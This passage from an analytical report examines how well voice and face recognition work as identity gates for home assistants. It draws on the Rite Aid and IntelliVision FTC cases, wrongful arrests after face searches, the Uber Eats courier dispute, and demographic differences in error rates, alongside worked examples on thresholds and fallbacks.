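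Even with the stricter threshold, the gate is hardly worth having. If asking for a PIN is a fifth as bad as a wrongful refusal, as in the earlier example, and only the owner knows the PIN, asking every time has an expected harm of 0.200, compared with 0.187 for the gate. A spoof detector would help more than the stricter threshold. If it catches 90% of copies, wrongly rejects 3% of natural speech, and makes its errors independently of the recogniser, the best threshold is 0.6 again and the expected harm falls to about 0.10. If the detector catches only half the copies because they come from an unfamiliar synthesiser, the expected harm rises again to about 0.18.

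The ASVspoof 5 challenge used a-DCF, an error measure on which lower scores are better, to rank systems that combine speaker recognition with spoof detection. The best minimum a-DCF was 0.28 for teams restricted to the supplied data and 0.07 for teams that could use models trained on outside data. *USTC-KXDIGIT System Description for ASVspoof5 Challenge* (2024) reports that one entry using outside data scored from 0.037 on the easiest attack to 0.197 on the hardest.

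The challenge's weights don't suit a gate for payments, so even a score as low as 0.07 doesn't show that a system is good enough for one. The formula was approximately 1.58 × FNMR + 0.16 × FMR + 0.84 × S. Accepting everybody, copies included, would score 1.00, and refusing everybody would score 1.58. The formula therefore rates having no voice check as better than refusing everybody. Developers can keep the formula, but they have to set their own weights.

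The share of attempts that will use copied voices is harder to estimate than the share that will come from visitors. Fraudsters go where their attempts succeed, so a weak gate can raise the share of copies after a product goes on sale. A pilot study with honest households would find almost none. This is a good reason to cap the share of spoofs accepted, as Android does for phone locks, instead of relying only on an estimate of how often spoofs will occur.

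### Voice as one signal among several

Defenders of voice identification can point out that the checks it replaced were weak too, because fraudsters steal or guess personal information and people forget their security numbers. HSBC UK (2021) credited Voice ID, which then had 2.8 million active customers, with preventing £249 million of attempted fraud in a year and identifying over 43,000 fraudulent calls since its introduction.

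These figures suggest that the system caught many criminals who used their own voices. They don't include the fraudulent calls it missed or the customers it wrongly refused, so an error rate can't be calculated from them. HSBC UK wrote at the time that fraudsters "can't replicate someone's voice". Software can now do this, so the figures are a poor guide to how well the system would work today. Wang and colleagues note that a few seconds of speech can be enough to copy a voice, and that doing so no longer takes special expertise.

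A more durable defence is to combine voice with other checks. Santander announced a check that combines the customer's voice with the phone number they call from, according to FF News' *Santander makes telephone banking more convenient than ever*. *Voice Identification*, from the private bank C. Hoare & Co., describes voice as an addition to the bank's existing security. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports that banks are working on stepped-up verification.

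Adding a second check to voice matching helps if the bank requires both and they fail independently. If the voice check accepts 40% of copied voices and only 1% of fraudsters can pass the other check, 0.4% get through both. The benefit disappears if a voice match replaces the other check. AIB (NI)'s *What is Voice ID?* describes a spoken phrase that replaces security questions. Additional signals also add less protection if software can imitate them together. PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) warns that AI is learning to imitate customers' behaviour, such as how fast they type, as well as their voices and faces.

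A home speaker has fewer signals to combine than a bank does. A bank can check which phone a caller is using, but everyone in a home uses the same speaker. A relative may also have years of videos of the owner talking, which could be used to copy the owner's voice. HomeView's phone check adds a second signal, but it does little against someone who lives with the owner.

With the invented error rates above, voice alone is unsuitable for approving payments. If a wrongly approved payment is 1,000 times as bad as a refusal and 1% of requests use copied voices, the strictest threshold in the table gives an expected loss of about 1.2, which is worse than refusing everybody. Adding the detector that catches 90% of copies reduces the loss to 0.30, which is still more than the 0.20 for always asking for a PIN. Without a detector, voice alone would be better than the PIN only if fewer than about one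 request in 6,600 used a copied voice.

Access to someone's messages can also give access to their money. Many services text their customers sign-in codes, so an assistant that reads messages aloud may reveal the code used as a second check on a bank account. Letting an impostor send messages puts other people at risk, because they will trust what appears to come from the owner. McConvey (2026), in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*, reports that fraudsters took €95 million from the bank Fideuram using AI impersonation. The fraud isn't known to have involved a voice-recognition gate, but it shows how much money can be stolen through a convincing impersonation.

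An assistant can still use voice as a reason to refuse a request. HSBC UK compares incoming calls with a library of known fraudsters' voices, and a match counts against the caller. A household assistant could require a PIN or an unlocked phone for every payment, and also refuse if the voice is clearly wrong. A fraudster with a copied voice would then still need the PIN or phone, and a visitor who had seen someone type the PIN could still be refused because of their voice. An owner with a sore throat would sometimes have to approve a payment on their phone.

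## False accusations from face matching: Rite Aid, police searches and the IntelliVision case

There is rarely a public record when a home assistant mistakes one person for another. Mistakes by shops and police forces that search for suspects by face are much better documented, because the people wrongly accused complained or sued.

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters, according to EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, filed a complaint against the company and a proposed settlement. The account below follows the FTC's allegations, which never went to trial. Rite Aid replied that the allegations concerned a pilot that ran in a limited number of stores and had ended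 more than three years earlier, according to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*.

### Rite Aid's watchlist

The FTC (2023) alleges that Rite Aid enrolled at least tens of thousands of "persons of interest" and generally kept their pictures indefinitely. Rite Aid trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Staff took pictures from security cameras and their own phones, and sometimes photographed a driving licence or a video monitor. Company policy required even lighting, a frontal view and a neutral expression, but an employee told the supplier that most of the security camera images were inadequate. Many of the incidents happened at night, when the cameras worked worst.

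The software compared shoppers' faces with this list. If a match scored above a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its suppliers, employees received an alert on their phones with both pictures and an instruction. For most entries, the instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the score, so employees couldn't tell a match that had barely passed the threshold from a strong one.

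Rite Aid told employees to act only if they believed the match was correct, but never trained them to compare faces. Employees were also supposed to call out the enrolled person's name before acting, but most entries had no name. Even when the alert's instructions were only to observe the shopper or offer customer service, employees recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them.

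### A face from the Bronx in Los Angeles

Between December 2019 and July 2020, Rite Aid employees recorded thousands of false matches, even though they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. The locations of the alerts suggest there were many more. Over 5,000 alerts came from stores more than 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the person. Over 2,000 followed an alert for the same enrolled person at a distant store so quickly that one person could hardly have set off both.

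A few pictures caused a large share of the problems. Employees in the Bronx enrolled one in May 2020, and by July it had produced over 1,000 alerts, nearly 5% of the company's total for that period. More than 99% of these alerts came from stores in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of them, and it was always "Bad Match". Another picture produced over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 stores.

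An average false match rate (FMR) can hide a few pictures that cause most of the false alerts. In an invented example, a list has 20,000 pictures. Ten of them each falsely match one stranger in 1,000, and the rest each falsely match one in 10 million. The average FMR is about 1 in 1.7 million, which sounds excellent, but the ten bad pictures cause 83% of the false alerts.

This problem could easily occur in a home. A template recorded in a dim hallway or a noisy kitchen might match many visitors, even if the recogniser's average FMR is low. A developer could check for this at enrolment by comparing the new template with those of a set of strangers, like the cohort that EgoMem uses for voices, and asking the person to enrol again if too many strangers score high. Rite Aid, by contrast, kept pictures active after they had caused numerous false matches.

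### What happened to the shoppers

Acting on false matches, Rite Aid employees followed shoppers, searched them, and ordered them to leave before they could buy medicines. According to customer complaints, employees also accused people of shoplifting in front of their children, coworkers or employers. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, who was so distraught that her mother missed work. In another store, employees called the police about a Black woman whom the software had matched to a picture of what they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They had both pictures but noticed the mistake only after acting on the alert.

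Rite Aid didn't ask either of its suppliers for test results, and it didn't measure the rate of false matches during its pilot. The first supplier's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification, and the second supplier's alerts labelled matches only as "PROBABLE". The FTC didn't treat these disclaimers as an excuse and listed the failure to test among Rite Aid's own failures. Developers who build an assistant on a free face or voice model usually get it without a warranty too, so they would be unwise to assume that someone else has vouched for its accuracy.

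The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC argued in its complaint that benefits to consumers or competition didn't outweigh the harms. Choosing a match threshold involves a similar comparison, but Rite Aid had apparently never weighed the harms to shoppers. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

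### From one in a million to 20 a day

A very low FMR per comparison can still lead to many false accusations if the list is long and few of the people who walk past the camera are on it. Assume that:

- the watchlist has 20,000 entries;
- the FMR is 1 in 1 million per comparison, the upper limit that Apple gives for Face ID;
- 1,000 people visit the store each day, and one of them is on the list;
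- the software recognises that person 90% of the time.

By the formula for searches among N people, each of the other 999 visitors has a 2% chance of matching someone on the list. The store gets about 20 false alerts and 0.9 correct ones a day, so only about 4% of alerts are right. An employee who trusts every alert will accuse about 22 innocent people for each person who is on the list.

Having employees check the pictures only partly solves the problem. Even professional face examiners have made errors about 30% of the time on simulated searches, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the American Civil Liberties Union filed for a man whom police had wrongly arrested. If store employees had the same error rate on both false and correct alerts, they would confront about six innocent visitors and 0.6 people from the list a day, so nine out of ten confrontations would still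 be mistakes. They might do worse, because the software picks out lookalikes, whose faces are the hardest to tell apart.

The share of alerts that are right also depends on how many visitors are on the list. If ten of the 1,000 visitors were on it, 31% of alerts would be right, with the same software and threshold. Shortening the list has an even larger effect. With 200 local entries, and still one listed visitor a day, the store would get 0.2 false alerts a day and 82% of alerts would be right. It would miss thieves from elsewhere, but it would no longer compare shoppers in Los Angeles with a face from the Bronx.

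These figures aren't an estimate for Rite Aid, where the share of alerts that came from the Bronx picture implies a total of about 20,000 in two or three months, or roughly one to three per store per day. Rite Aid may have used a stricter threshold, had fewer visitors or captured fewer usable faces. Without recorded outcomes, nobody can work out what share of its alerts were right. The same multiplication applies to any live search of a crowd. INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* describes one such search, a UK Border Force pilot that scanned thousands of faces on the Dublin–Holyhead ferry route.

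### Wrongful arrests after police searches

A police search usually starts with a picture of an unknown suspect and returns a list of the most similar faces in a database. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU told CBS News that officers often mistake a face on this list for a confirmed match. If the suspect isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent. FACES, a database that Florida police can search, held over 38.5 million images in 2022. Even at a false match rate of 1 in 1 million, a picture of a person who isn't in it would match nearly 40 of those images on average.

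By June 2026, 15 people were publicly known to have been wrongly arrested in the United States after a face search, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). In April, Yu and Wessler had named 14 of them, including three arrested in 2025, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. Police in New York arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. The fifteenth, Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children before prosecutors in Florida dropped the charges in May 2026.

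When the ACLU sued over an earlier arrest in Detroit, supporters of the technology called it an isolated mistake. The count of known wrongful arrests doesn't show how rare such mistakes are, because it doesn't include the number of searches. The count is also probably too low, since people can't complain about a false match if they don't know that software selected them. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, in June 2021 without telling the court that the lead came from face recognition, and her case became public only in April 2026.

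### A "93% match"

In November 2023, a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lives more than 300 miles away, became the suspect. According to the ACLU's complaint, an officer photographed the security footage on a computer screen, with the man's face partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant at the county sheriff's office then apparently ran these photographs through a face recognition program and reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features."

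The investigator put this figure in his application for an arrest warrant, but it was a similarity score, not a 93% probability that Dillon was the man. Without calibration, nobody could say how strong the evidence was, and the sergeant apparently didn't mention any other candidate's score. If the next face on the list scored 92%, the figure would hardly have distinguished Dillon from that person.

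Other evidence favoured Dillon. The restaurant's manager had called the man a regular customer. Dillon told the investigator on the phone that he had never been to the town and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. Number-plate cameras had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county. The investigator left all of this out of the application, and a judge signed the warrant. Dillon spent a night in jail in August 2024 and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

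A photo lineup probably made the case look strong. The manager picked Dillon out of six pictures and wrote that she was 100% sure. But the lineup was not independent of the face match, because the software had selected Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the footage, while police choose the other faces in a lineup to resemble the suspect.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a witness picks the culprit 80% of the time when he is in the lineup. The witness might pick an innocent suspect one time in six if police found him by means unrelated to his appearance, so a pick is 4.8 times as likely if the suspect is guilty. If witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, that ratio falls to 1.3, and the lineup adds almost no evidence. In more than half of the 15 known cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a lineup after a false match.

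An assistant that checks the owner's voice after matching her face can still mistake her sister for her, since the sister may look and sound like her, whereas a PIN doesn't depend on resemblance.

### Correct matches and wrong conclusions

Some of these arrests involved more than a recognition error. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, and she spent more than five months in custody. She lost her home, car and dog, and sued for $10 million in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

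According to the police chief in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), a neighbouring police department had searched with the photograph on the thief's fake ID. Fargo's detectives had assumed that the match came from surveillance pictures of the thief. The person in the ID photograph needn't have been the person at the bank, so even a perfect recogniser wouldn't have prevented this error.

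A Reno casino's face recognition software rated Jason Killinger a 100% match for a man the casino had banned for sleeping there, according to Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*. The officer who arrested Killinger in 2023 said that Killinger might have a doppelgänger, but he seems to have given the "100%" more weight than his own doubt.

Detroit and Indiana no longer let police make an arrest based only on a face search followed by a lineup. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky went further, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. The ruling lets Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit against the detective continue but doesn't decide it. His case is not on the ACLU's list. Many police departments already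 had a similar rule on paper. Jacksonville Beach's policy called matches "strictly investigative leads" but didn't specify what officers had to check before asking for a warrant.

### When an accuracy claim becomes unlawful

In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, a supplier of face recognition software, of making false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims about it. The software is part of several consumer products, including smart home security systems, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Consent Order Against IntelliVision for False or Misleading Claims*.

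| What IntelliVision claimed | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | It lacked the evidence |
| Zero gender or racial bias | It lacked the evidence |
| Training on millions of faces | It used images of about 100,000 people, plus altered copies |
| A photo or video can't fool the software | It lacked adequate evidence |

Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* gives the figure of 100,000 and adds that NIST's test results undermined the company's claims. The Record describes the altered copies, which the FTC calls "variants". Altering a picture can make a model more robust to changes in lighting or angle, but it doesn't add another person, so ten copies each of 100,000 people make a million images of only 100,000 faces.

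The word "unsubstantiated" matters most for other developers. The FTC had to prove only that the company had no adequate basis for what it told customers, not that the software was biased or easy to fool. The FTC can therefore act against a supplier over a claim that later turns out to be true.

Two of IntelliVision's claims were also too absolute for any test to support. If software rejects all 3,000 photographs held up to the camera, the rule of three only shows that it accepts fewer than about 1 in 1,000 photographs of that kind. A test can likewise put an upper limit on the difference between two groups of people, but it can't show that there is none.

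The FTC's order prohibits IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy, its performance for different groups, or its ability to detect spoofs. The company can claim the software is unbiased only if it has "competent and reliable testing", according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024). The FTC made the order final in mid-January 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025). The order binds only IntelliVision and sets no minimum accuracy.

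A claim can also mislead when its number is right. If the maker of a home assistant advertises a pass@1 of 99% as "99% accurate voice recognition", most buyers will think the device keeps visitors out, which pass@1 doesn't measure.

### Errors that nobody in the room complains about

The base-rate problem is much smaller in a home, because the device has a handful of templates instead of 20,000 and most of the people who talk to it live there. Suppose six people have enrolled, the FMR is 0.1% per comparison, the device recognises members 95% of the time, and visitors make one request in ten. Ignoring mix-ups between members, about one accepted request in 1,400 comes from a visitor. At the FMR of 2% that Zhang and colleagues used for real voices, the share rises to about one in 76. Both rates are far lower than the store's, where 24 of every 25 alerts were wrong.

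At Rite Aid, the software harmed the person it misidentified, who was standing in the shop and knew at once that something was wrong. But when an assistant mistakes a visitor for Beth, the harm falls on Beth, who may never find out, and the visitor has no reason to object. A supplier that judges its gate by the number of complaints will therefore think it works better than it does.

The assistant also has no guard to check a match before it acts. Rite Aid's experience suggests that an untrained guard adds little, but people could at least report a bad match. An assistant could give Beth a similar option by sending her phone a list of the private requests it answered in her name and letting her mark any that weren't hers. Few people would read such a list every day. Asking only about matches close to the threshold would take less effort, but it would miss a sister who scored well above it.

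A home device can produce false accusations too. If it mistakes a guest for the family's teenage daughter and saves the guest's question about drugs to her history, a parent who reads it may not believe the daughter's denial. The device could leave out the name when the evidence is weak, or record that the speaker was "probably" the daughter. If it recorded a percentage instead, the developer would have to calibrate that figure first, or the parent could misread it the way the police misread Dillon's 93%.

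## Couriers locked out by face checks, and error rates that differ between groups

A stricter threshold would have spared some of Rite Aid's shoppers a false accusation, but in an identity gate it also rejects more legitimate users. A phone owner who is rejected loses a few seconds. MeriTalk, covering a 2019 NIST study, quotes the view that a false negative in one-to-one matching "might be merely an inconvenience". But Pa Edrissa Manjang, a courier in Oxfordshire, lost access to his work because of repeated mismatches.

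### An account closed for "continued mismatches"

Manjang, who is Black, began delivering for Uber Eats in November 2019. At first the app didn't regularly ask him for selfies. The company then increased the checks, which used Microsoft's software, and in 2021 it told him it was removing his account because of "continued mismatches", according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. Couriers must pass the check to get work through the app, and Uber introduced it as a safety feature to meet its UK licensing requirements, according to Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias*.

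In October 2021 Manjang brought an employment tribunal claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule to everybody that puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. A single face-matching threshold can be such a rule. Uber Eats tried to have the claim struck out, but the judge refused after a hearing in 2022 and largely confirmed that decision in September 2023, as Moss (2024) reports in *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim*.

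Uber said the check keeps users safe and includes "robust human review", so that software alone doesn't make decisions about someone's livelihood. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, and a drivers' union funded the case. The union called the number of selfies racial harassment. The EHRC's chair, Baroness Falkner, objected that nobody had told Manjang that the company was deactivating his account, or given him an effective way to challenge the technology.

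The two sides settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum. Uber Eats had reinstated Manjang, and he was still working for it. The settlement came before the final hearing, which was listed for that November, so it left open whether the software was racially biased, as BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly April 2024* (2024) notes. Microsoft had previously admitted that its face recognition works less well for people from ethnic minorities, according to BBC News, but that doesn't establish why the software rejected Manjang.

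"Continued mismatches" are much weaker evidence that someone else is using an account if the software has trouble recognising some people. In an invented example, couriers take 200 checks a year and lose their accounts after five failures. A rightful courier with a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 0.5% fails about once a year and has a 0.4% chance of losing the account. With an FNMR ten times higher, at 5%, the chance is 97%.

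Human review helps only if the reviewers are good at comparing faces. Grother notes that software is far better than people at recognising strangers, especially when the reviewer is tired, untrained or looking at faces from an unfamiliar demographic group. A reviewer who knows the software has rejected the courier several times may also defer to it.

### One threshold, very different false match rates

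The largest measured differences between groups are in false matches. Grother gives figures for an algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023, at a threshold with a nominal false match rate of about 1 in 33,000.

| Pairs of different people from the same group | FMR |
|---|---|
| Men born in Poland, aged 20 to 35 | about 1 in 16,000 |
| Women born in Kenya, aged up to 20 | about 1 in 200 |
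| Women born in Nigeria, aged over 65 | about 1 in 72 |

The last rate is more than 200 times the first. These rates are for one algorithm, and others differ a great deal, but NIST has found the same general pattern since 2019. Most algorithms have higher FMRs for women, for people from East Asia and Africa, and for the old and the very young, though some Chinese algorithms have low FMRs on Chinese faces. NIST uses country of birth because most of its photographs have no record of race. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) limits the comparison to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where birthplace is a reasonable proxy for race.

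Database searches show similar gaps. At a threshold where about 1 in 500 searches for East European women gave a false positive, one algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 16 East Asian women but only about 1 in 1,300 East European men.

A home assistant needs a low FMR within groups, because an owner's visitors often share her background and sometimes her sex and age. Suppose three women born in Nigeria and aged over 65 have enrolled, and a friend of the same age and origin visits. If the comparisons are independent, the Innovatrics algorithm would falsely match her to one of them about 4% of the time. For three young Polish men and a friend from the same group, the chance would be about 1 in 5,300. A supplier that quoted the nominal rate to both households would greatly understate the first household's risk.

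### Why false matches vary more than false non-matches

False matches and false non-matches have different causes, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of results from its face recognition evaluation. False non-matches depend strongly on picture quality. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. Better photography can remove much of the difference in false non-match rates between groups.

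False matches occur even between well-lit, high-quality portraits. If the training data contained few people from a group, the network may have learned too little about what distinguishes them, so it gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from that group.

A threshold set far above the average impostor score magnifies the effect of score differences between groups. If impostor scores follow a bell curve, an FMR of 1 in 33,000 requires a threshold about four standard deviations above their average. If one group's impostor scores are one standard deviation higher, its FMR rises to about 1 in 770, or 43 times the original rate. Under the same assumption, if a group's genuine scores are one standard deviation lower, an FNMR of 1% rises to about 9%, a much smaller factor because the error was less rare to begin with.

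In an invented example, impostor scores average 0.10 in group A and 0.15 in group B, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both. Genuine scores average 0.70 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

| Threshold | FMR, group A | FMR, group B | FNMR, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.10% | 0.47% | 0.8% |
| 0.46 | 0.016% | 0.10% | 2.3% |

At a threshold of 0.41, group A has the intended FMR of 0.1%, while group B's is nearly five times as high. Raising the threshold to 0.46 gives group B the intended protection but roughly triples refusals for everyone. If the camera also photographs group B badly, lowering the group's average genuine score to 0.64, its FNMR rises from 2.8% to 6.7%, so the people the stricter threshold should protect are also refused most often.

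False non-match rates can still differ enough between groups to matter. Grother reports that a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when it searched for them ten years after they had enrolled as young teenagers. Recognition was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60, and men were easier to recognise than women except in their teens. A family that enrols a 13-year-old will probably need to take new pictures as the child grows.

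### Accent, age, sex and speech impairment

Voice studies are smaller, and many report an equal error rate (EER) for each group. These figures hide the problem in the example above, because each group's EER is measured at a threshold set for that group, while a product usually applies one threshold to everyone.

*Inclusive Speaker Verification with Adaptive Thresholding* (Jain and Wang, 2021), a paper from the cable company Comcast, measured the effect of using one threshold for both men and women. The recogniser accepted 1% of same-sex impostors at a threshold of 0.30 for men and 0.34 for women. Applying the women's threshold to men raised the men's false non-match rate from 1.3% to 2.3%. The test had only 25 men and 15 women, so the exact thresholds may not hold elsewhere.

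Qu, Todisco and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Fair-Gate*, with 1,251 speakers. They made it harder by comparing people only with others of the same sex and nationality. Their table appears to swap the headings of the two error rates, since they had set the threshold for an FMR of 1%. With the headings corrected, their best model rejected 4.5% of women's genuine attempts and 3.8% of men's.

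Noise can widen such gaps. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 recognisers and found an average difference of 0.9 percentage points between women's and men's equal error rates on clean speech. With added noise, the average difference was between 1.2 and 4.9 points. Neither sex had consistently higher error rates across the recognisers. Part of the increase may be chance, because the noisy tests had 555 comparisons per group instead of 5,000.

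The evidence on accents suggests that calibration is the main weakness. Estevez and Ferrer (2022), in *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents*, found that recognisers separated speakers reasonably well across English accents, but their likelihood ratios were badly wrong for some accents that were rare in the training data. A group with a normal equal error rate (EER) can therefore still have far too many refusals or false matches at the product's threshold.

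Speaking a second language doesn't always make recognition worse. In *FROST-EMA* (2025), a study of Finnish and Russian speakers, women's equal error rate (EER) fell from 5.2% in their native language to 3.3% in their second, while men's rose from 3.3% to 4.3%. A developer couldn't safely use either result to predict how an accent would affect a particular user.

Children are the hardest group to recognise. Jain and Wang tested 100 children on a recogniser that had no children in its training data. Even with a very lax target of accepting 10% of impostors, the threshold had to be 0.52 for grades 1 to 5, 0.38 for grades 6 and 7, and 0.23 for grades 8 to 10. Using 0.52 for every grade raised the oldest group's FNMR from 8% to 83%. Researchers have since trained recognisers for both children and adults, but *An Age-Agnostic System for Robust Speaker Verification* (2025) still lists narrowing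 the gap between them as future work.

The effect of speech impairment is harder to assess. Kamel and colleagues report an average EER of 31.8% on recordings of speakers with dysarthria, a condition in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech unclear. An identity gate with that error rate would be nearly useless, but five of the 12 recognisers were general speech models not trained for speaker recognition, which raises the average. Comparing this result with error rates on other collections of recordings can't isolate the effect of dysarthria, because the collections differ in other ways too. To do that, a supplier would have to test people with and without dysarthria in the same rooms, with the same microphones and phrases.

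### Better training data

The most attractive remedy is a recogniser that works equally well for everyone, because it needs no special treatment of any group. Estevez and Ferrer found that simply rebalancing the data reduced calibration errors for rare accents. Changing supplier can also help. On the UK's Police National Database, Cognitec's face search algorithm gave false positives in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, as Quinn reports in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. An algorithm from Idemia, intended for its successor, gave no false positives in any group over a range of thresholds and still found everyone it should have, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

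Training a recogniser on equal numbers of women and men doesn't guarantee that it will make errors at the same rate for both. When Jain and Wang retrained theirs on 2,858 of each, women and men still needed different thresholds (0.34 and 0.31). Discarding the surplus men also left less training data, and the overall equal error rate (EER) rose from 0.8% to 1.2%.

Qu and colleagues instead penalised the network during training when it learned to identify one sex better than the other. On their two larger tests, a score for inequality between the sexes fell from 0.11 to 0.05 and from 0.10 to 0.07. On the smallest, which had only 40 speakers, it rose from 0.16 to 0.26. That increase may mean little, but a buyer can't assume that a recogniser trained for fairness will be fair in every setting.

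Developers can also overcorrect. Essex police paused their live face recognition after a study found racial bias, possibly caused by overtraining on Black faces, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

### Calibration and thresholds by group

A developer who can't retrain the recogniser can fit a separate calibration formula for each group. A single threshold on the likelihood ratio then means the same thing for every group. Fitting the formulas requires recordings from many people in each group, and these are scarce for the accents and impairments where calibration is most needed.

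Calibration also doesn't equalise error rates between groups. Suppose the likelihood ratios are perfectly calibrated in two groups, but the recogniser separates voices better in the first, with an EER of 0.6% against 2.3%. If the scores follow bell curves, then at the earlier threshold of 5.6 for reading messages, the recogniser refuses 1.6% of rightful users in the first group and 5.8% in the second, and admits 0.2% and 0.8% of impostors. The threshold minimises the average harm from errors within each group, but the second group still has higher rates of both false refusals and false matches.

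Setting a separate threshold for each group, as Jain and Wang propose, can equalise the false match rate. They suggest that a bank could take a customer's sex and age from its records, and that a shared television or smart speaker could infer them from the user's voice. Their classifier got the sex of all 40 people right in 4,715 recordings.

A test on forty adult celebrities is weak evidence of how well the software would work in a household with a teenage boy or a woman with a deep voice. When the software mislabels someone, it also applies the wrong threshold. If it took a 15-year-old girl for an eight-year-old, it would reject most of her requests. Jain and Wang's thresholds differed most between age groups, but they hadn't yet built a classifier for age.

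Many people would object to a smart speaker that guesses their ethnicity, even to serve them better, and the guess itself would be sensitive information. People of mixed background may fit none of the categories. NIST's sign-in rules avoid these problems by requiring one fixed threshold. If a developer uses groups, the software should take the group from the owner's enrolment rather than from whoever is speaking. Otherwise an impostor could disguise their voice to get a more lenient threshold.

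Much of the benefit may be achievable without naming a group. The enrolment check suggested after the Rite Aid case compares each new template with those of a cohort of strangers, and it could also set a stricter threshold for templates that resemble many of theirs. The cohort has to include people like the owner, because comparing an elderly woman's template with those of young men wouldn't reveal that it matches many other elderly women.

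### A limit for the worst-off group

The simplest rule is to raise the shared threshold until even the group with the highest FMR is within the limit. Nobody has to disclose their group to the assistant, although the supplier needs that information from its test participants. The higher threshold causes more refusals for everybody, as in the example with groups A and B.

The national council of British police forces ordered a higher threshold for facial recognition searches of the Police National Database. The change greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed the decision a month later, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Some of the lost matches would have been false, so the police lost fewer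 useful leads than the drop suggests.

When the threshold removed a lead, the police had no second check that could recover it. A home assistant can ask for a PIN or an unlocked phone, so limiting the error rate for the worst-off group is much more practical there.

### What a fallback costs the person who needs it

In the earlier threshold example, a PIN check with a cost of 0.2 raised the likelihood ratio needed to read messages from 5.6 to 28. The gate can be stricter with a fallback because, after a false non-match, the rightful user only has to enter a PIN and doesn't lose the whole request.

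Without a fallback, the rule favours a lower threshold. Suppose 99% of a delivery company's face checks come from the rightful courier, an unauthorised driver does harm of 1,000, and wrongly losing the account does the courier harm of 500. The company should close the account only if the picture is at least 50 times more probable for somebody else than for the rightful courier, which is a likelihood ratio of about 0.02. If it can instead offer a prompt check in person, which does harm of 5 and which only the rightful courier passes, it can ask for that check whenever the ratio is below about 2. These harm figures are invented, but a company that offers no effective appeal can't justify its threshold as if a refusal were a minor delay.

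In an assistant, the people most likely to need the fallback include children and teenagers whose voices have changed, speakers with accents that were rare in training, and anyone whom a shelf camera sees from a bad angle or in poor light. Frightened people may also need it, because the assistant may refuse them just when they urgently need to send a message. Kamel and colleagues' 12 recognisers had an average EER of 8.3% when people enrolled and spoke in a neutral voice, and 25.6% when they enrolled in a neutral voice and then sounded fearful.

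The fallback is harder for some of them than for others. A stroke or Parkinson's disease can cause dysarthria and also make it hard to use a keypad, and some people choose a voice assistant because they can't easily use their hands. If the burden of entering a PIN is 0.8 for such a user instead of 0.2, the rule gives a threshold of about 7 instead of 28. The lower threshold means fewer refusals but makes the inbox less private. An easier second check, such as a phone that a carer has set up to unlock by face, would reduce both problems.

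A developer could also let each owner set their own match threshold. Anna's threshold mainly affects her own data, so she can decide whether she would rather type a PIN twice a day or run a greater risk that her sister hears her messages. A false match could also expose what other people wrote to her, which is a reason to keep a minimum threshold.

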